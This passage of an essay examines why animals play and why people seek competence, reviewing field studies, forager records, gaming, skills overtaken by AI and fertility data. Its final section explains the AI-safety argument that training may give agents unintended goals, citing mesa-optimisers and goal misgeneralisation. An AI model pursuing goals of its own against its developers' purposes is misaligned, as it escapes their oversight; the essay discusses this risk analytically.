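1. is voluntary and spontaneous;
2. is characteristic of the species and recurs, though not always in the same form;
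3. has no function in the context where it occurs, though it may resemble behaviour that does;
4. differs in form from the functional version;
5. occurs when the animal is healthy and unstressed.

Under the third criterion, biologists call a behaviour play partly because they cannot see what it is for. Citing play as proof that animals do useless things would therefore be circular. The criterion also applies only to the moment of playing, so it does not rule out a delayed benefit.

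If animals play only when they are healthy, as the fifth criterion requires, healthy animals will play more. They will also tend to live longer and have more young, so playful animals would do better on average even if play did nothing for them.

Kunz and colleagues expect play to be adaptive because it is common and costly, but they describe empirical support for the many theories of its evolution as scarce.

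### Playful animals that did better

The most direct evidence about fitness comes from male dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Two or three adult males cooperate to herd a female, keeping her with them for hours or weeks and synchronising their movements and calls. Young dolphins act this out years before they can breed, taking turns as the herding male or the female. Holmes and her co-authors, in *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins* (2024), used 32 years of records and found that males that spent more time in the herding role as juveniles fathered more calves.

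In the Sarasota Dolphin Research Program's *Playful Young Male Dolphins in Western Australia Grow Up to Have More*, Holmes reports that the team watched young males play between 1998 and 2003 and had up to 22 years of genetic paternity data on each. Males don't mature sexually until they are 12 to 15 years old, so the benefit came long after the play. The play also looks like practice. Juvenile males make the popping call that adult males use to keep a female close, but with an erratic rhythm. Males with strong bonds, who are likely to become allies, are more likely to synchronise their movements.

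The correlation is specific enough to be hard to dismiss, and the University of Bristol called such evidence rare when it announced the study. But a large or dominant youngster might get the herding role more often and later get more females for the same reason. The Western Daily Press (2024) reports that the team wants further work on whether body size and dominance contributed. Play may also have helped by strengthening friendships between future allies, which would make it useful even if it didn't improve anyone's herding skill.

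Robert and Johanna Fagen looked at survival instead, studying brown bears on Admiralty Island in Alaska for ten years. The National Institute for Play reports that they found a link between play and long-term survival. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes attribute the benefit to fewer stress-related deaths among young bears that played. It is especially important here to rule out poor health as the explanation, since a sick cub plays less and is also more likely to die.

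Belding's ground squirrels play mostly in their first two weeks above ground. In 2014 Scott Nunes reported that females that played more as juveniles defended their territories more intensely as mothers and were more likely to wean a litter as yearlings. But an earlier study from his group, *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)*, found that heavier juveniles played more. If heavier females also raise litters more easily, body weight could explain some of the playful females' later success.

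Research on wild Assamese macaques is unusual because it measured a drawback of play as well as a benefit. Berghänel (2016), in *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)*, recorded the play of 17 young macaques from birth and noted when each first showed any of 38 motor skills, such as ways of climbing and leaping. He also estimated their body size monthly from photographs. The macaques that played more acquired skills sooner but grew more slowly. Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, calculate that play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth.

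Earlier studies had found the opposite, that playful animals grow faster, but they had not accounted for food, and a well-fed animal can both play more and grow faster. Berghänel accounted for the monthly food supply. He also checked whether skill led the macaques to play more, and a time-series analysis suggested that play had sped up their learning. These results contradict the old theory that animals play only with energy left over after growth.

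It is less clear whether the young macaques gained more than they lost. Berghänel thinks slower growth probably delays maturity, which could mean fewer offspring, but agility might prevent a fatal fall. The data stop before adulthood, so they cannot show which effect is larger. Males played more than females, learned faster and grew less. Berghänel suggests these differences may suit the sexes' different roles as adults.

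### Frequent players that did no better

Meerkats are the best-known case in which a researcher looked for a benefit of play and found none. Lynda Sharpe compared how much young meerkats play-fought with how they fared later. According to *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* (Allison, Reed and colleagues, 2020), she found that practice did not help meerkats win play fights, and that neither the amount of play fighting nor success at it predicted which of them became dominant. This is strong evidence against the idea that play fighting trains meerkats to fight. The lack of benefit is more puzzling because play uses energy. When researchers fed meerkat pups so well that they no longer needed to beg, the pups played more, which suggests that they normally have to limit their play.

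Knowable Magazine reports that kittens raised with plenty of toys did not become especially successful hunters. Play would be expected to have a delayed benefit for kittens, since they stalk and pounce as if hunting.

Results for pigs are mixed. Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, cite a study in which piglets that play-fought more before weaning later won more contests if they were female but fewer if they were male. They also staged fights between unfamiliar pigs, expecting the playful ones to be better at judging an opponent's strength, but how long and hard these pigs fought seemed to depend only on their own strength. The researchers suggest that play teaches a pig how strong it is, though they proposed this benefit after their original prediction failed.

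Allison and colleagues tested whether play improves skill with objects by studying 50 otters in British zoos and wildlife parks. Otters often lie on their backs and pass a stone rapidly between their paws, a habit called rock juggling. Forty-four were Asian small-clawed otters, which extract crabs and shellfish from their shells, and six were smooth-coated otters, which mainly eat fish. The researchers checked what each otter was doing every three minutes, for about 12 hours in all. They then gave the otters minced meat inside medicine bottles with loosened lids, slit tennis balls and pairs of toy bricks.

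Otters that juggled often were no more likely to get the meat out of the puzzles, and the frequent jugglers that succeeded were no faster. But the otters had to understand how to open the puzzles as well as use their paws, and many of the older otters had arthritis. Frequent jugglers also spent longer handling the puzzles, so they may have been enjoying them. Some smooth-coated otters broke a puzzle open and kept playing with it instead of eating the food.

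The otters juggled more when at least two hours had passed since their last meal. Allison and colleagues suggest that juggling may be misdirected foraging. If so, it is a poor example of White's effectance, which should operate when no bodily need is urgent. However, a camera in one zoo's den recorded adults juggling in 17 of 383 clips when hungry and 8 of 173 when full, or about 5 per cent of clips in both cases.

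Juggling became less common with age among otters up to 11 years old, as expected if its purpose is to train the young. But otters older than 11, which were past the average life expectancy in captivity, juggled more than the younger ones. The older otters all lived at the same park, so something about the park may explain the difference. Allison and colleagues suggest the older otters had time and energy to spare because they had no pups to raise.

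Macaques in Japan and Bali also have a lasting habit with no agreed use. They clack stones together, push them around and scratch the ground with them. Jean-Baptiste Leca, who has long studied these monkeys, told Knowable Magazine that he had seen no evidence that the habit helps them use stones for practical tasks, such as cracking nuts. Some especially playful youngsters became leaders of their troops, but he could not tell whether playing with stones had anything to do with it.

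Unlike the otters, Japanese macaques handle stones more when people feed them several times a day, and less in bad weather or after a visit from the vet. Old macaques also handle stones often. Charmalie Nahallage and Michael Huffman, who studied the macaques, proposed that the habit might slow mental decline. If they are right, this benefit comes when a macaque is unlikely to have more offspring, so selection would have had little opportunity to favour the habit for that reason.

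### Taking play away

Comparing playful animals with less playful ones cannot show whether play causes later differences, because researchers do not choose which animals play. Size, health, rank or a good mother could make an animal both more playful and more successful later. Researchers can also miss a real benefit if their sample is small or they measure the wrong skill. An experiment that prevents some animals from playing avoids the first problem, though it can create others.

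Ryan, Kuan and Nunes ran a field experiment with 115 young ground squirrels from 21 litters. They assigned each litter at random to one of three groups. In the first, whenever squirrels played, a researcher walked towards them until they stopped. In the second, the researcher walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. The third group was left alone. Before and after the two weeks in which most play occurs, a person walked towards each squirrel and recorded the distance between them when the squirrel noticed the person and when it fled.

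| Measure | Left alone | Disturbed between games | Disturbed during games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play interactions per hour | 4.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Average length of play (seconds) | 20.9 | 21.5 | 9.7 |
| Distance at noticing the person, final ÷ initial | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Distance at fleeing, final ÷ initial | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A squirrel that at first fled when a person was 6 metres away would typically flee at about 10 metres two weeks later, but at only about 7 metres if people had interrupted its play. This difference was statistically significant, while the difference in noticing the person fell just short of significance. All the squirrels tended to become more cautious, but those that played less did so more slowly.

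A serious alternative explanation is that squirrels in the interrupted group had got used to people walking straight at them without harming them, which is also how the researchers tested them. The group disturbed between games only partly controls for this, because people walked through its area rather than straight at the squirrels. The researchers acknowledge that the interruptions themselves may have changed how the squirrels judged danger. They did not compare later survival or breeding, so the experiment does not show that the extra caution was worth the effort of playing.

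Laboratory rats allow a stricter test. Older experiments kept young rats completely alone, which was stressful in itself. In *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (2023), Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues instead divided cages with a transparent barrier containing 98 small holes. Two rats of the same sex could see, hear, smell and touch each other through it, but they could not wrestle. The barrier stayed in place for about two weeks in one version and about three and a half in another. Afterwards the rats lived together again, and the researchers tested them as adults.

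After the shorter separation, males from behind the barrier mounted receptive females at a lower rate than males that had lived normally. After the longer one, they mounted less often in total, and fewer ejaculated than the researchers expected from normal males. The females' sexual behaviour did not change. Neither sex became more anxious or worse at remembering objects, which suggests that the separation had not harmed the rats generally.

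These results are good evidence that something in juvenile contact prepares male rats for mating. They do not prove that play was responsible, because the barrier also prevented the rats from huddling and grooming each other properly. A 20-minute test of mating behaviour also doesn't measure how many offspring a male produces. Still, random differences in health or size are much less likely to explain these results than the dolphin or bear results.

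### How much play is enough

The rat and meerkat results are compatible because the rat deprivation experiments compared ordinary play with almost none, while Sharpe compared meerkats that all played to some extent. Play might be like vitamin C, in that a severe shortage causes disease but more than enough brings no further benefit.

Sergio Pellis, a neuroscientist who has studied play in rats for decades, found with others that rats without playmates grow up with a less developed prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in decisions and social behaviour. But he told Knowable Magazine that a little play is probably enough to prevent this, judging by studies of rats, ground squirrels and other rodents. If he is right, much of a playful rat's play continues past the point of sufficient skill, which is one of the four tests of excess.

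That conclusion assumes that no other benefit keeps growing with more play. The dolphin results suggest that one sometimes does, since Holmes found that more time in the herding role went with more calves. A young animal also cannot tell when its brain has had enough play. A drive that continues well past the threshold may be a precaution that does little harm, although the growth that young macaques gave up suggests that the harm is not always small.

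In 2001 Marek Špinka and colleagues proposed a different benefit of play, which they called training for the unexpected. In their view, animals at play deliberately put themselves at a disadvantage so that they briefly lose control of their bodies or the situation and have to recover. They learn to cope physically and emotionally with a fall or a surprise attack when mistakes are not very dangerous. This would explain why play looks so unlike efficient drill, which the practice model of Mallpress and Špinka left unexplained.

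The hypothesis predicts a benefit in emergencies, so it is consistent with the findings that play did not help meerkats win fights or otters open bottles. That also makes it harder to refute. Pellis reports that rats without play experience cope badly with unfamiliar environments, as the hypothesis predicts. But the rats kept behind Marquardt's barrier were no more anxious than others in an open arena or on a raised maze, though both were new to them. A fairer test would be to tip a rat off balance or startle it and measure how quickly it recovers.

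Leca offers the by-product account as another possibility. Young animals need to explore to find food and learn about their surroundings, and those with enough brainpower, time and food may extend this interest in novelty to play. Octopuses, for example, seldom seem to play in the wild, where they are busy hiding and hunting, but they readily play with toys in a tank. Spider monkeys, which eat fruit, play much more than howler monkeys, which spend much of the day digesting leaves. However, the delayed-benefit account also predicts that animals will practise most when they have time and energy to spare, so these comparisons do not favour either account.

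The form of the play is more informative. Young male dolphins practise the particular call and manoeuvres they will need as adults, which delayed benefit explains much better than a general appetite for novelty does. Delayed benefit explains stone handling less well, because stone handling continues into old age and has not led to any known skill. The by-product account seems more plausible there. As Kunz and colleagues point out, play may well include several kinds of behaviour with different origins. If so, a benefit found in one kind is weak evidence about another.

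### Invented problems and adult play

Young animals mostly play at things that adults of their species do, such as fighting, fleeing or mating. Children do this too, but they also hop between chalk lines or pretend that the living-room floor is lava. Most of the preschoolers in Chu and Schulz's experiments made an easy errand harder when they were playing. Other animals may handicap themselves in a chase or a wrestling match, but children can invent rules and replace them within hours. If people evolved a tendency to play this way, it is a tendency to invent problems in general, and selection can hardly have favoured practising any particular one.

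Researchers have not found a clear benefit of play for children either. In 2013 Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed studies of pretend play and found no consistent evidence that it improved problem-solving, creativity, intelligence or social skills. Play could still have the general benefit that Schulz suspects, but the usual comparison of more and less playful children might never detect it, particularly if nearly all children play enough to get it.

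People also continue to play as adults, whereas play in most mammals declines between late infancy and adolescence. Adult bonobos play too, as do adult dogs, which people have bred to remain puppyish throughout life. But a person may take up a completely new skill in retirement, such as playing the violin, whereas an old macaque that handles stones is continuing a habit common in its troop.

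## Surveys and population records: foragers, games, obsolete skills and family size

The taste for learning evolved among hunter-gatherers and may have been useful to them even late in life, though a person who takes up the violin at 65 today has no obvious use for the skill. Records from recent foraging societies give some idea of how long a skill was worth improving and how it benefited the person who had it. Recent foragers do not live exactly as their ancestors did, and no society in the largest collection of hunting records relies entirely on wild food.

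### How long it takes to become a good hunter

*The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) combines about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places, ranging from Canada to New Guinea. It estimates a curve of skill against age for each hunter, with separate parameters for how fast skill grows and declines. The model separates skill from working time and technology, which also affect how much meat a hunter brings home.

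The average hunter's skill peaks at 33, but he already has 89 per cent of his maximum at 18 and stays at or above that level until after 56. At 80 he may still have two-thirds of his maximum. The average peak comes at about 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea, and at 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. At every site the peak comes after physical and reproductive maturity.

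In Mallpress and Špinka's model, the animal has nothing left to practise for once it is ready to breed. A human hunter can still improve after that age, so it is not surprising that the desire for skill lasts into adulthood. But his skill increases by only about an eighth between the ages of 18 and 33. If hunting is typical, most of the gain in food comes early, and a strong desire to improve at 45 needs some other explanation.

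Late practice might still be useful if it slowed the decline in skill. Within a community, hunters differ more in how fast they decline than in how fast they learn, and Koster and colleagues list strength, knowledge and motivation as possible reasons. They could not test these explanations because most of their records contain only the hunters' ages.

The early part of the curve is also uncertain. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* notes that only 7 per cent of the observations came from people under 20, and 0.2 per cent from children under 10. The records therefore contain little evidence about the years in which play should matter most. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* describes a study of the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm as well as forage, in which people had acquired most of their skills, including those for producing food, by age 20.

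### Whether better hunters have more children

*Why do good hunters have higher reproductive success?* (Smith, 2004) reviewed data from the Ache, Hadza, !Kung, Lamalera and Meriam. In all five societies, better hunters had more reproductive success than other men of their age. This may be because a good hunter feeds his own children better, because people who eat his meat repay him, or because he earns a good name that leads others to help him. Hunting might also be a costly signal, one that advertises a man's qualities because a weaker man could not imitate it. Or healthy men might both hunt better and father more children, without one causing the other.

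The last possibility also complicates studies of playful animals. Smith could not rule out any of these explanations, but thought the first three fit poorly with how hunters share meat from large animals. They often give it to the whole camp, apparently without conditions, so their own families gain little extra and people who never repay them still eat.

Later evidence also suggests that status matters more than food. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. Hunting skill counted as one source of status, along with physical strength and size, wealth and political influence. The average correlation between status and reproductive success was 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31), and the correlation for hunting skill was about as strong as for the other sources. Status was more strongly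 linked to the number of mates and children than to child survival. If skilled men did better mainly by feeding their families, the link with child survival should have been stronger, although many children die of causes that no father can prevent.

A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in reproductive success. Selection can act on an effect of that size over many generations. But the result covers only men and does not separate the desire for skill from skill itself.

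The Batek, who forage in the rainforest of Malaysia, are an apparent exception. In *Foraging Performance, Prosociality, and Kin Presence Do Not Predict Lifetime Reproductive Success*, Kraft, Venkataraman and colleagues (2018) compared records of the food that 25 men and 19 women brought back to camp in 1975 and 1976 with family histories that continued until 2016. Men who brought back more food did not have more surviving children, and neither did women.

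The Batek share food widely and disapprove of boasting. A successful hunter usually walks quietly into camp and hands the animal to someone else to butcher. Yet according to Kraft and colleagues, the Batek took "quiet satisfaction in their skills". This might be competence motivation without any reward in status. But a camp has about 34 people, who probably know who caught the animal even if he doesn't mention it. The sample was also very small. If the true correlation were 0.19, a study of 25 men would detect it only about one time in seven.

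If skill mainly brings status, this could explain why the drive has no obvious stopping point. A hunter who reliably feeds his family gains little more food by improving, but a man who wants to be the best hunter in camp has to improve for as long as his rivals do. How much skill is enough then depends on other people, so someone who practises long after he can get enough food may still need more skill to win regard.

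### What Hadza foragers say and choose

Foragers may see their own motives differently. In *Why Hunt?*, Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella (2022) interviewed 110 Hadza in northern Tanzania. When asked an open question about why they go out for food, most gave a practical answer, such as getting food or feeding their family. Four mentioned enjoyment, and one mentioned showing skill. The interviewers then offered seven motives one at a time. Nearly everyone agreed with all seven, so the participants' ranking of them is more informative.

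| Reason for hunting or gathering | Women who ranked it first (of 56) | Men who ranked it first (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| To feed spouse and children | 16 | 9 |
| To show everyone their skill | 13 | 18 |
| To get food for others | 9 | 7 |
| To get food for themselves | 9 | 4 |
| For enjoyment | 3 | 8 |
| To get food for attractive people of the opposite sex | 2 | 7 |
| To avoid complaints | 4 | 1 |

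Twice as many men put showing their skill first as put their family first. But hardly anyone had mentioned skill until the interviewers suggested it, and people may not know or admit why they hunt. The interviewers' list of reasons did not include becoming a better hunter, and someone may enjoy hunting for the walk or the chase. The interviews therefore support status as a motive but do not compare it with a desire for competence.

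Stibbard-Hawkes, Amir and Apicella (2023), in *A cost for signaling*, tested how much 196 Hadza adults would give up to display their skill. They could play a game of aim and a game of searching. In some versions they had to give up honey to play, and in some, successful players won a coloured bracelet that others could see. The aim game was popular with everyone when they could keep their honey, but most people would not give it up to continue with either game. Men were more willing than women, and people under 37, especially young men, were more willing than older people.

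The difference by age and sex fits the status explanation, because young men probably have the most to gain from impressing mates and rivals. The reluctance to give up honey resembles the behaviour of the kea, which liked removing lids but not when it meant giving up better food. Both the people and the kea liked using a skill, but put food first when the two conflicted.

### Video games

Video games give players far more frequent and clearer evidence of competence than most useful work does. A hunter may walk all day, come home with nothing, and not know whether he chose badly or was unlucky. A player sees within a second whether a jump succeeded and can immediately try again. Designers usually raise the difficulty as the player improves, so the next success is nearly always within reach. Many games also display progress as points, levels or new abilities.

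In three laboratory studies reported in *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006), Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski found that people enjoyed a game more, and were keener to play again, when they felt competent and free to make their own choices. In a survey of people who played online with others, feeling competent, autonomous and connected to others each independently predicted enjoyment and plans to keep playing. But the players rated their own competence and enjoyment, so those who were having fun may have judged themselves more skilful.

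Nick Ballou and Sebastian Deterding developed this approach in their Basic Needs in Games model (2024). They argue that the effect of games on mental health depends on whether playing satisfies or frustrates a person's needs, not just on how long they play. People return to games they expect to be satisfying, and may play more to make up for needs unmet elsewhere.

An earlier survey by the same two researchers and two colleagues gave mixed support to the idea that games compensate for unmet needs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many of the 285 players described using games to regain something they were missing. But in their ratings, players whose needs were better satisfied in daily life also got more satisfaction from games. If the need for competence worked like hunger, people who lacked competence elsewhere might get the most from playing.

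Games are a good place to look for harmful excess because designers can supply the feeling of competence without any of the benefits that skill used to bring. The World Health Organization defines gaming disorder as losing control over play, putting it ahead of other activities and continuing despite serious harm, usually for at least a year. *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* (Matthew Stevens and colleagues, 2021) combined 53 studies and estimated that about 3 per cent of people meet criteria of this kind, or about 2 per cent in the studies with better samples. Przybylski, Netta Weinstein and Kou Murayama (2017) surveyed four countries and put the figure at between 0.3 and 1 per cent of the general population.

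So most people do not lose control of their playing, even when designers have made it unusually easy to feel competent. Not every case of disorder is evidence of an excessive desire for competence, because people also play to escape worries, be with friends or win random prizes. But these estimates leave out smaller harms that do not amount to a disorder, such as sleeping an hour less every night because of a game.

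### Skills that machines perform better

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and within about ten years programs on ordinary computers could beat anyone. People no longer need to be good at chess to find the best move. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess site, reached 100 million registered members in December 2022.

Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess player brought in beginners. Engines may also have attracted players by making it easy to practise and find mistakes. We therefore cannot tell from the figure what would have happened without superhuman machines, but it does show that such machines need not put people off a skill.

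Top players may react differently. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in four of five games. Being the best evidently mattered to Lee, who retired in 2019 and told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

Other professional Go players kept working at the game. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves since 1950. Players made better decisions and tried new moves more often after superhuman programs appeared. But professionals had prizes and reputations to win, so we can't conclude from their improvement that they loved the skill for its own sake. The number of amateurs is also inconclusive evidence, because in Japan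 it had been falling for decades before AlphaGo and a further decline could have other causes.

Chess and Go are also imperfect tests of whether interest survives the loss of a skill's use. Neither game ever had much use apart from beating other people, and a club player can still win tournaments, raise a rating and impress friends now that machines play better. Human chess tournaments are far more popular than games between computers, so people don't watch only to see the best possible chess.

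Morse code is a better example because sending it was once a job. Ships and coastal stations had mostly abandoned it by 1999, and the United States stopped requiring it for amateur radio licences in 2007. Some radio amateurs still learn it and practise for speed, much like the telegraph operator who keeps practising after the last office has closed. The comparison is imperfect because Morse can still get through when a voice signal is too weak, and a fast operator earns the respect of other amateurs.

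Mathematical skill is used to find proofs, and AI began to do this on a large scale in 2026. The blog post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in six months. Mathematicians kept working. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but the solution relied on an outside force acting on the fluid. Two months later Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had made heavy use of AI themselves, released a proof that needed no such force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

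They also cared who got the credit. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported Buckmaster's complaint that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI denied having seen that work. The dispute suggests that status was at stake, though people can want both recognition and a good problem to work on.

Mathematicians may also want answers more than they want skill. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations break down should be pleased when a machine settles the question, but someone who wants to be able to prove it will be disappointed, or will try to understand the proof and go further. A few months of work by people with careers in the subject cannot show which motive is stronger, or how many would continue if nobody paid or admired them.

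### Career choice and love of a skill

University enrolment figures at first seem to conflict with this evidence. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in these programmes fell by 18 per cent and graduate enrolment by 27 per cent. Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly, so students were choosing other subjects rather than avoiding university.

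A degree takes years and costs money, and most students need a job afterwards. Someone who loves programming may reasonably train as a nurse and write programs at weekends. The fall in enrolment is therefore good evidence that many people had chosen computing for the career, but not that they stopped enjoying it. If job prospects fully explain the fall, the students who still enrol should on average be more interested in programming for its own sake than earlier students were, and the number of hobby programmers should not have fallen much. Testing either prediction requires data other than enrolment figures. Chess avoids this problem because hardly anyone learned it to earn a living, so few people lost salaries to chess engines.

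Working with AI might also weaken interest directly. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as writing an email, a Facebook post or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a different one alone. Fortune (2025) reports that intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent and boredom rose by 20 per cent after people worked with AI.

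People did better work on the first task with AI, but did no better on the second, which they did alone. According to Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025), they also felt more in control when working alone. This is a problem for Deci and Ryan's theory, in which a stronger sense of autonomy should support intrinsic motivation. Perhaps people felt less competent without the help, and this outweighed the gain in control. Or the second task may have seemed slow by comparison.

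The contrast could wear off within hours, and people rarely write performance reviews for pleasure. Wu and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about returning to routine work without help than about losing a skill one loves. Results from education mostly show the opposite effect. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which students' motivation rose when they used generative AI. Both sets of results could hold if AI makes a task more enjoyable while people have it and less enjoyable just after they lose it. Neither set shows whether people practise less over several years.

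### Whether striving for success reduces descendants

Under the strictest test, competence-seeking is excessive only if it lowers reproductive success. The forager studies suggest that skill once raised reproductive success a little, at least for men, but the effect may have changed since. People in rich countries spend many years acquiring skills and have few children.

The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has proposed that selection favoured people who strove for wealth and status and who limited their families when more children would have threatened those goals. In his account, this was adaptive in the past because richer and more respected parents raised more children who survived to have families of their own. In a modern economy, wages depend on skill and parents can spend almost without limit on training each child, but nearly all children survive anyway. The same motives might then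 lead people to have fewer descendants. Some writers on AI cite such striving as evidence that evolution did align people to status.

A rival explanation is that small families are still adaptive in the long run, because well-educated children might pass on their advantages and eventually have more descendants than the children of larger families. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009.

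Counting living descendants would have been misleading, because some were too young to have finished having children. Goodman and colleagues therefore estimated each person's fitness as

fitness = Σ rᵢ × bᵢ

The sum covers all of the person's descendants. For descendant i, b is the number of further children the researchers expected, given the descendant's age, sex and existing children. The share of the descendant's genes that came from the original person is r, which is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild. A granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. A daughter past childbearing would add nothing, because she can expect no more children and her existing children are counted separately.

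Small families did help children get ahead. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also considerably more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Some of these advantages lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren, and they were greatest in families that already had a high social position.

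But a person's estimated fitness rose in nearly a straight line with their number of children, and did not level off even for the largest families. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness. This is strong evidence that limiting family size had not given people more descendants by 2009, and it is what Kaplan's account predicts.

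The evidence does not show that the desire for competence caused the small families. Goodman and colleagues recorded family size, social position and education, but not how much people wanted to be good at things. In their data, having few children reduced the number of descendants, but coming from a high-status family did not. People whose parents were unskilled manual workers had an estimated fitness about a tenth of a standard deviation lower than people from senior white-collar families.

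Other Swedish records fit this. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* used scores from military service tests and compared brothers, which removes much of the influence of family background. Compared with men of average ability, the lowest-scoring group had 0.58 fewer children and the highest-scoring group had 0.14 more. The study covered only men, and ability is not the same as a desire for skill. But if becoming highly competent greatly reduced men's fertility, the most able men would be unlikely to have the most children.

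*Skills, education and fertility* (2019) notes that most research finds lower fertility where people have more education. However, years of education are a poor measure of how much someone likes learning, because people often study to earn higher wages or because their parents expect it. Family background may also affect both how long people study and how many children they have.

Contraception could lower fertility even if nobody's motives had changed. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several evolutionary explanations, one of which requires only that contraception has separated sex from reproduction, so that a desire for sex no longer reliably leads to children. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* adds that children in modern economies no longer help to produce food, and that parents have fewer relatives nearby to help raise them.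 Both changes increase what parents must provide for each child, whether or not the parents care about skill.

A direct test would measure how strongly people pursue skills before they have children, and then compare siblings over the rest of their lives. It would need to separate people who practise for money or admiration from those who would practise without either. A survey of middle-aged pianists could not serve as this test, because people without children have more evenings free to play.

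## The argument from human evolution to trained agents

Kaplan argued that people go on striving for wealth and status after the striving has stopped giving them more descendants. Some writers on AI safety draw a lesson from such cases. They treat natural selection as a kind of training, and human motives as an example of what training can produce. Most of them discuss sex, sugar and contraception, and say little about skill. Applied to competence, their argument has five steps:

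1. Natural selection favoured competence because skilled people left more descendants.
2. It did so by giving people a desire for competence itself. It did not give them a desire for descendants and leave them to work out that skill would help.
3. The desire persisted when conditions changed and more skill no longer led to more descendants.
4. Developers who train an artificial agent also reward competence as a means to something else.
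5. A trained agent may therefore come to want competence for its own sake, and go on pursuing it when it no longer serves the developers' purpose.

### Where the argument comes from

Much of the vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They separate the purpose for which someone made a system from any goal that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer looked for something that would, but the cap does not look for anything. A neural network might. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its score. The result could be a network that compares possible plans by a standard of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. In symbols,

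θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the parameters, π is a policy, O_base is the objective the developers use to score policies, and O_mesa is the network's own standard for rating them. The right-hand part assumes that the network picks the policy it rates best. The left-hand part gives the parameters whose policy earns the highest score. Training scores only the policy, so two networks with different standards score equally well if they behave alike.

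If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the agent that seeks red things navigates skilfully to the furniture. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce a goal that merely correlates with the objective, rather than the objective itself. A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to work out that eating and cooperating help. A child would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A built-in dislike of pain saves the child this calculation, and works as long as pain and fitness stay reliably connected. Sorg and colleagues' results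 support this idea, since a built-in bonus helped their agents most when the agents could plan only a few steps ahead.

The 2019 paper calls the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but its more careful arguments do not depend on the comparison.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on evolution more heavily in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of its online supplements, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, describes squirrels that hoard nuts without understanding winter. Natural selection could produce an instinct to hoard much more easily than a squirrel that could plan its own reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares think training produces shallow drives in the same way. They write that the role of AI developers is "that of natural selection" rather than that of an engineer.

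Another supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, comes closest to discussing competence. Prehistoric people who wanted "a better method for chipping flint handaxes" and kept working towards it were more likely to find one. By the same reasoning, training an AI to solve very hard problems should favour persistence. But an agent can keep trying to cure a disease without caring about its own skill.

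Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a very capable AI would share the human love of discovery. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they point out that a mind can estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be, and investigate when the estimate is high enough, without having to enjoy it. They allow that AIs may "get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values", and so come to want some means as ends. Even so, they expect that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might replace such a drive with the calculation, which would not distract it with useless puzzles. They use the analogy with human evolution to predict that AIs will want strange things, and a love of mastery is only one possibility.

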